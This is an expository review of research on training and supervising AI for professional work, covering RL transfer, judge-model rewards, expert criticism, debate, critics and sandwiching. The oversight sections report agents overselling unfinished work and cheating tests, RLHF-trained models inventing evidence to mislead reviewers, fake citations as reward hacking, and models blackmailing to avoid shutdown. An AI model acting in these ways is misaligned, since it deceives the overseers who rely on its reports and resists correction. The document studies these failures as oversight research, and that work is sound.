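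Most surprisingly, RL on mathematics raised the chat score from 26.5 to 64.2, which is 71% of the improvement from RL on chat. On AlpacaEval, the share was only 45%. This transfer is likely because the untrained model often gave muddled or incomplete replies, and practice on mathematics taught it to work through a request and finish. A model that already did this would gain much less.

To improve further, the model needed open-ended requests as well as a reward model. Using the reward model on mathematics problems raised the chat score by only 1.6 points, probably because two correct solutions to the same problem don't differ much in ways that people care about. Mathematics scores hardly depended on the type of reward. RL on chat did almost as well on MATH500 as RL with the answer check, apparently because a good reward model has learned to recognise sound reasoning. Training on mathematics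 first and chat afterwards gave high scores on both: 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard.

The best chat scores therefore came from copying judgements rather than answers. The order was the same on a model twice the size, which scored 45.6 before training, 69.0 after RL on mathematics and 85.1 after RL on chat. It also held when a different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged the replies, but RL on chat then led RL on mathematics by only 7.7 points instead of 15.2. The original judge may therefore share some of the reward model's preferences.

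The study's setup differs from professional work. The models were small and wrote a single reply without extended reasoning first. A judge model's preference for a chat reply also doesn't show whether a lawyer could rely on that reply.

### Whether the gains reach law and medicine

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result. It compared 18 open models that had been through RL, mostly on mathematics or code, with the models they had started from, using 16 benchmarks. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points on the kinds of task that the RL had covered, but fell by an average of 3.19 points on other kinds, where 12 of the 18 models did worse. The results varied widely. One coding model gained 30 points on code and lost 23 elsewhere, while another gained about 25 points on both.

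Models trained on mathematics improved at code, and vice versa. But on questions about law, medicine, finance and fact-checking, their accuracy barely changed, falling by an average of 0.27 points.

Because these models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of one small model themselves, each on 40,000 problems. The copy trained on mathematics got better at mathematics and code but worse at the knowledge benchmarks. The copy trained on knowledge questions from many subjects also got better at mathematics and worse at the knowledge benchmarks. Hu and colleagues think this is because law, finance and medicine have no common method of reasoning, so practice in one doesn't help much with another.

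The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Yin and colleagues started from a model that had not been trained as an assistant and scored how good its replies were, whereas Hu and colleagues mostly started from models that already answered questions competently and scored whether their answers were right. RL on mathematics could easily teach a model to organise a reply without teaching it any law. Yin and colleagues' own science test fits this explanation, since the model scored 43.4% both before and after RL on mathematics.

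Studies disagree about how much harm narrow training does. Yin and colleagues found almost no losses from RL, while Hu and colleagues found many. Differences in the models' size and starting point may explain this, but neither study tested that directly. Neither measured open-ended professional work, such as writing a treatment plan or a settlement strategy, which matters most here.

The choice between imitation and RL may also matter less than whose attempts the model learns from. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* examined over 20 open models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics did not carry their gains over to other fields. Models trained with RL carried over more of their gains than those trained by copying solutions. But in controlled experiments, the main cause of this difference was training on the model's own attempts, which helped whether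 the feedback was a reward or a teacher's corrections.

Developers need to know how much practice on checkable tasks would replace practice on the task they want a model to learn. The researcher Pfau guessed in a forum comment that it would take 3 to 10 times as many examples if the tasks were closely related. For instance, a model might practise on olympiad problems to get better at comparing the clarity of two proofs. The multiplier could be far larger for a distant task such as counselling.

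### Comparing free-form answers with a reference

If transfer is unreliable, developers have to train on professional tasks directly, but experts don't have time to score every attempt. One solution is for an expert to write the right answer once and a judge model to check whether each attempt matches it.

In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Chinese university exam questions. Medicine, law, economics and management were among the most common subjects. They removed the multiple-choice options, so the model had to write its own answer. A program that looks for an exact match would reject "heart attack" if the reference said "myocardial infarction", but a judge model can accept it.

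The judge also gives partial credit according to its own confidence. If $p_1$ is the probability it gives to "correct" and $p_0$ the probability it gives to "incorrect", the reward is

$$r=\frac{p_1}{p_0+p_1}$$

An answer that the judge considers 70% likely to be right therefore earns 0.7 instead of 1.

The model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 15.0% of test questions correctly before this training. Training it to copy the reference answers raised this to 23.1%, while RL raised it to 24.2% with exact matching and 31.2% with the judge. A general model ten times the size scored 22.6%. In a separate test, increasing the number of training questions from 20,000 to 100,000 raised accuracy from 30.8% to 35.0% with the judge, but lowered it from 26.2% to 16.9% with exact matching.

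The judge had learned from a larger model's verdicts, and that model also marked the test, so some of the advantage may come from tendencies the two models share. That can't explain all of it, because the judge also helped on MMLU-Pro, a standard multiple-choice test. A model from a similar run scored 50.0% there, compared with 45.9% for exact matching and 40.3% before RL.

Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of judge. When Su and colleagues used as the judge an ordinary small model that had not been taught to compare answers, accuracy fell to 10.9%, below its starting level.

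*Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs no judge. The model writes its own reasoning and is rewarded when that reasoning makes the expert's answer more probable. On several reasoning benchmarks, this matched or outperformed methods that use a judge. Calling it imitation or RL is almost a matter of taste, because the model copies the expert's conclusion but has to work out its own reasoning.

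Both methods depend on the reference answer being right and reasonably complete. The exam answers that Su and colleagues used were about four words long. That is enough to name the drug that treats a disease, but not to settle whether a company should buy its rival.

### Learning from written criticism

For work with no reference answer, an expert can criticise a sample of attempts, and a model can learn to criticise the rest in the same way. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tried this with Qwen3-8B writing short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 planning experiments in alignment research. A more capable Claude model took the place of a human expert in both tasks.

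The method goes in rounds:

1. The expert writes detailed criticism of several thousand attempts and scores them.
2. A grader, which is a copy of the weaker model, learns to reproduce these criticisms and scores.
3. The writing model trains by RL against the grader for a few hundred steps.
4. The expert criticises a fresh batch of attempts, the grader learns from them, and training continues.

The fresh criticism is necessary because RL changes what the model writes. After a few hundred steps, the model produces work unlike anything the grader learned from, and the grader overrates some of it.

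Ye and Benton measured success by the performance gap recovered, as in the Automated Alignment Researchers study. Here the maximum, 100%, means the model does as well as it does when the expert scores every attempt, which took on the order of 100,000 scores. For stories, the method recovered about 80% of the gap with up to 20 times fewer expert scores, and all of it with 3 times fewer. For research plans, it recovered all of the gap with 10 times fewer.

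Simpler methods did much worse. Without any training, the grader recovered 8% of the gap on stories and 39% on research plans. Giving it a rubric based on the expert's criticism raised the figure for stories to about 35% but did not help with research plans.

The written criticism mattered more than the scores. When the grader learned only from the expert's scores, the story-writing model began to exploit the grader within 200 steps in every round. A grader that learned only from the written criticism did as well as one that learned from both. The grader can't tell from a score of 62 that the ending was predictable, so it may attribute the low mark to something else.

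Even the least demanding version of the story experiment required 3,000 reviews at the start and 1,500 more in each round. If a human expert took ten minutes over each, the first batch would take 500 hours. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice. Recovering 100% of the gap means only that the expert rated the results as highly as it would have after scoring everything. Nobody carried out the research plans, and expert opinion of a plan has already proved a poor guide to how the research turns out.

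The investment company Vanguard has tried using far fewer reviews. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) had experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria and checked it against grades they had held back. They combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer.

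The combined reward helped mainly by giving attempts different scores. If a model succeeds one time in ten, all eight attempts in a group will fail 43% of the time ($0.9^8$), and RL learns nothing from a group with equal scores. Only 6.5% of groups had differing scores under a pass-or-fail reward, compared with 44% under the combined reward. Search results improved by up to 6%, a modest gain on a narrow task, and the researchers trained the model on general-knowledge questions rather than financial ones.

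### Fine-tuning on investors' judgement

Some judgements are easy for experts to make but hard to explain. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026) describes the hedge fund Bridgewater's work on six such tasks, such as deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investor. An article about President Trump's claim to Greenland did not matter, but one about a fall in share prices after his tariff threats did. Both concern politics and markets, and investors struggled to put the rule for telling them apart into words.

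Leading models agreed with the investors only about half the time when they received a plain description of each task. Better instructions raised agreement to the mid-70s in percentage terms, and the best model reached 78.2%. Bridgewater then trained an open model, Qwen3-235B, which started at 44.8%. A standard form of RL raised its agreement to 73.5%, and further changes to the training method raised it to 84.7%. The final model disagreed with the investors 30% less often than the best leading model and cost about a fourteenth as much to run.

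People who were not investors made the first training labels, and many were wrong. Correcting them all would have taken too much of the investors' time, so Bridgewater trained a model on the faulty labels and had it label the same documents again. Where the model's label differed from the original, the original was probably wrong or the case was hard, so an investor decided the label. This method saves a lot of work, but it misses any mistake the labellers made consistently, because the model would have learned to make it too.

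Both companies have an interest in the result, and Thinking Machines sells the training service that Bridgewater used. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the figures come from the companies' internal evaluation. Developers have since released stronger general models. Two of the six tasks are to find where boilerplate text begins, which takes little of an investor's judgment.

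The model learned by RL, but its reward was agreement with the investors, so it learned their standard. It could apply their judgement more consistently than they do, like the statistical models that outperformed the clinicians they copied. Bridgewater did not test whether the articles the model selects lead to better investments.

### What developers keep private

These experiments, mostly on small models, show what is possible but not how the leading models learned. Yin and colleagues note that production systems often combine verifiable rewards with reward models, and cite the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish what share of training goes to each method, how many expert answers and rubrics they buy, or which professions these cover. Hu and colleagues could study only models whose RL data were public, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters.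 Some details become public only after a failure, as when OpenAI explained that it had rewarded ChatGPT for users' thumbs-up ratings.

Without this information, nobody outside the developer can say how much of a leading model's skill at law or medicine comes from copying text, from training on chosen answers, or from RL. A new model may give better legal advice than the last one because its developer bought thousands of rubrics written by lawyers, or because the model practiced on code.

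RL works on tasks without a mechanical check, and in several of these experiments it did better than copying answers. This counts against the simple version of the claim, that weak rewards leave AI with little except imitation. But pretraining probably supplies most of the professional knowledge, since Hu and colleagues could detect none added by RL on mathematics. And nearly all the rewards for professional work come from experts' recorded opinions. An exception is the model that learned from the results of past experiments to pick the better of two research ideas.

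## Supervising AI on work that people cannot judge well

People who train a model to do work they can't judge well have two unattractive options. If the model imitates experts, other people can follow its work and will recognise many of its mistakes, but it will rarely be much better than the experts. If it learns by reinforcement learning (RL) from a fallible judge's scores, it can surpass the experts, but it partly learns to satisfy the judge, as the medical models did with lenient graders.

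A hypothetical example shows why this can go unnoticed. A model writes 100 reports, of which 70 are right, 20 contain obvious errors and 10 contain errors too subtle for reviewers to spot. Reviewers approve 80. RL then teaches the model to avoid obvious errors. It now gets 10 of those 20 reports right and makes subtle errors in the other 10. Reviewers approve all 100 reports, of which 80 are right. Approval and accuracy have both risen, but so has the share of approved reports that are wrong, from 12.5% to 20%.

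*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives citations as a simple real case. An answer with citations looks well sourced whether or not the sources exist. Somebody has to look the sources up to find out, which is expensive, so developers who collect people's preferences between answers usually skip this check.

People also miss faults in work they supervise themselves. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), participants had 30 minutes to analyse data with an AI agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers designed the task to produce a mistake called label leakage, where the data used to make a prediction already contain the answer. For example, a program that predicts which patients will return to hospital looks very accurate if its data include the date of their return. Of the 15 pieces of work that included a trained prediction model, 11 had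 this fault. The rate is probably lower in ordinary work.

### Training on people's approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether such training makes people worse at spotting wrong answers. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model with a reward based on people's judgements.) In one task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks had answer keys, so the researchers could check people's verdicts.

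For the questions, the reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on users' general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people checking programs in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

The researchers recruited 35 people to check answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to check programs, with ten minutes per program. None of them knew whether the model had produced a piece of work before or after RL.

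| Task and reward | Approval | People's error rate | Wrong work that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

After RL, the model's work itself was hardly more accurate. In the worst case, people judging it were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The trained model invented evidence for wrong answers, and its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for.

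Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. During RL, the model received only the opening of each story, which was usually too little to answer the question, and the reward model received none of the story. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could mainly learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues fixed this in the question-answering setup that used the general reward model, RL made the answers more accurate. However, they also switched to a newer model, and they did not repeat the tests with human reviewers or rerun the programming task, where the faults were milder.

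Wen defended the design, partly on the grounds that hurried reviewers don't read long sources either. The experiment now looks like a weak test of ordinary training, but it does show what can happen when neither the model nor its judge has access to the truth. The experiment could have avoided this, since anyone could have read the story, but it is normal in settlement advice because nobody can find out how a trial would have ended.

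### Agents that oversell their work

A reviewer often relies on the worker's own account of what was done. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, complained in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) that AI agents oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. He had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He found this behaviour worst on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that a program could not easily check.

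In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that users could interrupt it. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the old ones in use, did not add the interruptions, and tested nothing. The existing tests passed because the program was still running the old code. In its summary, the agent called its work an "additive approach". When he asked whether it had done the restructuring, it said no.

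Having a second agent review the work helps, but a misleading summary can fool the reviewer too. Greenblatt found that reviewers' assessments could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, partly because runs in which the agent cheated achieved less but looked better. Reviewers caught more cheating when he told them exactly what kind to look for.

This evidence comes mainly from one person's experience, and he gives anecdotes instead of counts. He also sets agents unusually hard tasks and leaves them to work alone for long periods, so he expects most users to see much less of this behaviour. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less. He often could not tell whether an agent was being misleading or had simply failed to notice the problem. He guesses that the behaviour comes from RL on tasks that are hard to check, where graders rewarded work that looked complete.

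Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced on tasks like his, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles, and a 45% chance that it would be almost gone. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it.

Tests with impossible coding tasks provide some firmer evidence, because any claim of success must be false. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' figures for slightly newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task 29% of the time.

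### Tasks that people systematically misjudge

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that training on approval can fail badly even if no agent is secretly working against its developers. Their argument concerns "fuzzy" tasks, which lack the clear criteria of "crisp" ones.

Many fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can specify exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but people can easily recognise one. Tasks are dangerous when most people make the same mistake on them. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it.

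When people cannot judge work well, their approval doesn't show that it is correct. Averaging more reviewers' verdicts can't remove a mistake they share, and reinforcement learning on those verdicts rewards work that contains the same mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to find AI's mistakes harder to catch than people's, partly because training on human approval has already removed the noticeable ones. AI agents also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. An agent testing whether another model is scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to that model. And agents produce far more work than people do, so reviewers have less time for each piece.

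Evidence from many agents may also be less independent than it looks. Suppose ten research papers each support the conclusion that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. If they all rely on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. Copies of the same model are especially likely to share an assumption.

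Most sciences correct such errors eventually. After an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905, physicists abandoned the aether. Bowkis and colleagues fear that alignment researchers won't get the same chance, because they may discover a mistake only after a company has released a dangerous model. Most professional mistakes do less damage, but some are never discovered.

Developers can prepare a model for this kind of work either by training it on related tasks that people judge well and relying on transfer, or by finding better ways to judge the work itself. To use transfer, a developer might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it becomes good at designing new ones. But a developer who can't judge the new tests can't tell whether the skill has transferred. Transfer has also been unreliable so far, since RL on mathematics did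 almost nothing to improve models' answers to questions about law and medicine.

The paper contains no experiments, and nobody has measured how much research, or how much professional work, people misjudge in this systematic way.

### A more hopeful view

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks it increasingly looks solvable. His main evidence in *Alignment is not solved*, written after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, comes from automated audits, in which one AI agent tries to provoke a model into bad behaviour and another model judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved greatly over six months, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. Simple fixes often worked. For example, Anthropic nearly eliminated one group of faults, which included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, by adding training data aimed at them.

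His main argument is that people need a model that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to continue the work, and that they don't have to align a superhuman AI themselves. They can understand what such a model does because it works in their own field. Many alignment research problems also have usable scores, such as the one the Automated Alignment Researchers tried to raise. A model that is poor at choosing promising ideas can try many ideas, keep those that work and repeat the experiments with the most interesting results several times.

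Leike concedes that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its supervision research focused on them for much of 2025. The researchers don't know why, but their best guess is that reasoning doesn't help much with the fuzzy tasks for which they have reliable answers, so methods that rely on it bring little benefit.

Leike disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues largely about how much judgement the research requires. He says that decisions based on research taste take up very little of researchers' time, and he has argued that most smaller judgement calls don't matter much. Bowkis and colleagues reply that apparently crisp work is full of judgement calls, including which behaviours to test and how to present the results. Greenblatt's experience gives them some support. Anthropic had described the models he found so prone to overselling as very well aligned, so audits can apparently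 miss this kind of fault.

### Splitting work into small checks

One way to improve judging is to give the reviewer less to judge at once. The model presents its answer and the argument for it, someone splits the argument into claims that a person can check separately, and a rule combines the results into a verdict.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use the example of a conference schedule. An organiser wants to know whether an AI's schedule contains any conflicts. Reading all of it at once is tiring, but checking whether one speaker is free at the scheduled time is easy. If a share $f$ of the requirements is violated, the chance that $k$ randomly chosen checks all miss the problem is

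$$(1-f)^k$$

Suppose the schedule has 200 requirements. If it violates 10 of them, 59 random checks give the organiser a 95% chance of finding a violation. If it violates only one, the organiser would need about 598 random checks for the same chance, because some requirements come up repeatedly. Checking all 200 in order would be quicker.

More checks also bring more false alarms. If the organiser wrongly sees a conflict in 1% of checks, a perfect schedule has only a 55% chance of passing 59 checks and a 13% chance of passing 200. Rechecking every reported conflict would remove most of these errors but take more time.

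Zhang and colleagues prove that a series of small checks can be reliable when one big check is not, if each small check is sufficiently easier than the big one and has a known chance of exposing a false claim. A schedule meets these conditions because all its requirements are written down, but legal strategy usually doesn't. A letter advising a client to settle may be bad advice even if every fact in it is right, because the lawyer gave one fact too much weight. Zhang and colleagues also cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their assessments of single steps varied widely, and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

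Developers can also train a model to write work that is easier to check. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike's (2024) talk about his time at OpenAI, describes an experiment with school mathematics problems. Researchers trained one model to solve each problem correctly, another to write a convincing wrong solution, and a small third model to tell the two apart. They rewarded the first model for being right and for convincing the small model. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became more accurate, but they became less accurate when the researchers rewarded only correct answers. However, the clearer model performed well below the best it could have reached, and the training required an answer key.

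### Using a model as a critic

A critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's work. A person then checks the critic's objections, or the model that did the work revises it.

Leike's talk also describes a critic for computer code, a model that OpenAI trained to find bugs that people had inserted into programs. It missed far fewer of these bugs than ChatGPT did. In a harder test on real solutions, people had to decide whether a program was correct without running it. Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'". People did slightly better on average with the critic's help, but the difference could have been chance.

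In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weaker model criticises a stronger one, much as a layperson might question an expert. The critic doesn't need the right answer, and might only point out that the reasoning skips a condition. The stronger model reads the criticism and answers again.

The model Phi-4 improved from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions and from 61.6% to 72.1% on following precise instructions with criticism from a model about a quarter of its size. Another model solved 45 of 60 competition math problems instead of 43 after criticism from a model that could solve only 24 of them.

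Much of the gain may come from having a second try. When Phi-4 made 16 attempts at each set of instructions, at least one attempt succeeded 77.8% of the time without criticism and 90.8% of the time with it. The researchers then replaced the criticism with comments chosen, where possible, because they had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. The success rate was 88.0%, so nearly four-fifths of the improvement remained. They did not test a second attempt without criticism.

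Jin and colleagues also trained models to answer as if they had already received the criticism. Accuracy in following precise instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. Accuracy on science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell to 39.3% by the end of training. For the training examples, the researchers kept only criticism that led to a correct revised answer, so they needed an answer key, which supervisors of hard-to-judge work don't have.

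### Debate between models

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two equally capable models argue for different answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find the flaw in a wrong answer can recognise it when the opposing model points it out. If training rewards the winner, arguing honestly should then become the best strategy.

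Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in experiments with 507 people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. They arranged the groups so that about half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic.

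Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy spoke three times, in at most 100 words. Other judges talked to a single copy that argued for one statement, which was false half the time.

Judges who read a debate improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, a statistically significant change, while judges who heard only one side went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But guessing would give 50%, and people were still wrong in more than four cases out of ten after a debate. The two groups also started from different levels, and the percentages suggest that one had only about 90 people and the other 80. If so, the 9-point difference between their final scores could easily be chance. People did better in groups, where a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

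AI judges improved less consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers one possible reason for these mixed results. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic agrees or disagrees with it, the two exchange arguments, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. For three of the five combinations of models, debate raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, though one of the three gained only 7 points with simpler instructions. Debate made no difference for the other two combinations.

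Debate helped when the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two cases where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to take the objections on trust and checked less itself. A single criticism, with no rebuttals, gave almost all of the benefit. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule.

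These experiments tested how well judges do but did not test what debaters learn when they are rewarded for winning. Carro and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 on that question. In one, training through debate reduced reward hacking compared with a standard method. In the other, it improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

All the debate experiments described here had answer keys, which the researchers needed to measure whether the judges were right. The results therefore don't show how well debate works on a question without one, such as whether a company should buy its rival.

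### Putting a layperson in charge of an expert's work

Researchers can test supervision on harder questions if somebody else knows the answers. Ajeya Cotra proposed a method called sandwiching in 2021, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried it on question answering in 2022. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a layperson supervising a model that is capable of the task but may not do what the layperson wants. The layperson may use aids such as a critic or a debate. The researchers then measure how much worse the results are than with an expert in charge.

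Suppose a tenant asks a model whether to accept a landlord's offer. Some laypeople judge the model's advice on their own, others judge it with a critic's help, and a housing lawyer then grades the same advice. If laypeople judge correctly 60% of the time on their own and 75% with the critic, while lawyers are right 90% of the time, the critic has closed half the gap between laypeople and lawyers.

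Professions suit this kind of test because patients and clients already depend on work they can't judge, while doctors and lawyers can usually judge it better. Bowkis and colleagues recommend using such tasks as stand-ins for work that nobody can judge yet. Leike points out that the method will eventually stop working, because researchers will run out of people who know more than the model.

The test also requires the expert to be right. If a layperson judges a share $a$ of the answers correctly, an expert judges a share $e$ correctly, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree in a share

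$$A=ae+(1-a)(1-e)$$

of cases. Suppose half the answers are good and each expert judges 80% of them correctly. Two such experts would have a kappa of 0.36, the same as the rough figure for physicians grading chatbot answers. Measured against one of them, the layperson's accuracy would appear to rise from 56% to 65%, when it had really risen from 60% to 75%. By the sample-size formula used earlier for two practitioners, researchers would need about 460 answers with the critic and 460 without it to detect the improvement reliably. With a perfect answer key, they would need about 150 of each.

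Random disagreement among experts therefore means the test needs more data, though averaging several experts' judgments would reduce the amount. But mistakes that experts share make the test invalid. If lawyers are too optimistic about their clients' chances, an aid that makes laypeople equally optimistic will look like a success.

Sandwiching therefore suits particular tasks better than whole professions. It should work well for most programming, diagnoses that a biopsy or later records can confirm, points of law, and proofs. With several graders, it should also work for much medical advice and some counselling skills, such as pacing a session. In each case, experts either have something reliable to check against or make different mistakes from their colleagues.

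Expert judgment is too unreliable when the question is whether a plan will succeed. This includes most strategic decisions in management and the choice of research problems in science. Even years of profits aren't enough to distinguish a chief executive's skill from luck, and scientific experts did no better than chance at predicting which of two ideas would work. Therapists are poor judges of which clients will get worse, and experienced lawyers forecast the outcomes of their own cases no better than junior lawyers do. On these questions, a layperson who learned to agree with the expert might be no closer to the truth.

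Researchers could judge a model's work against recorded outcomes instead of relying on an expert. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects whose results appeared after the model's training ended, so that the results can't be in its training data. Researchers could do the same with therapy clients whose progress a clinic has tracked. Recorded outcomes would help less with a merger or a settlement, because they don't show what would have happened if the parties had chosen differently.
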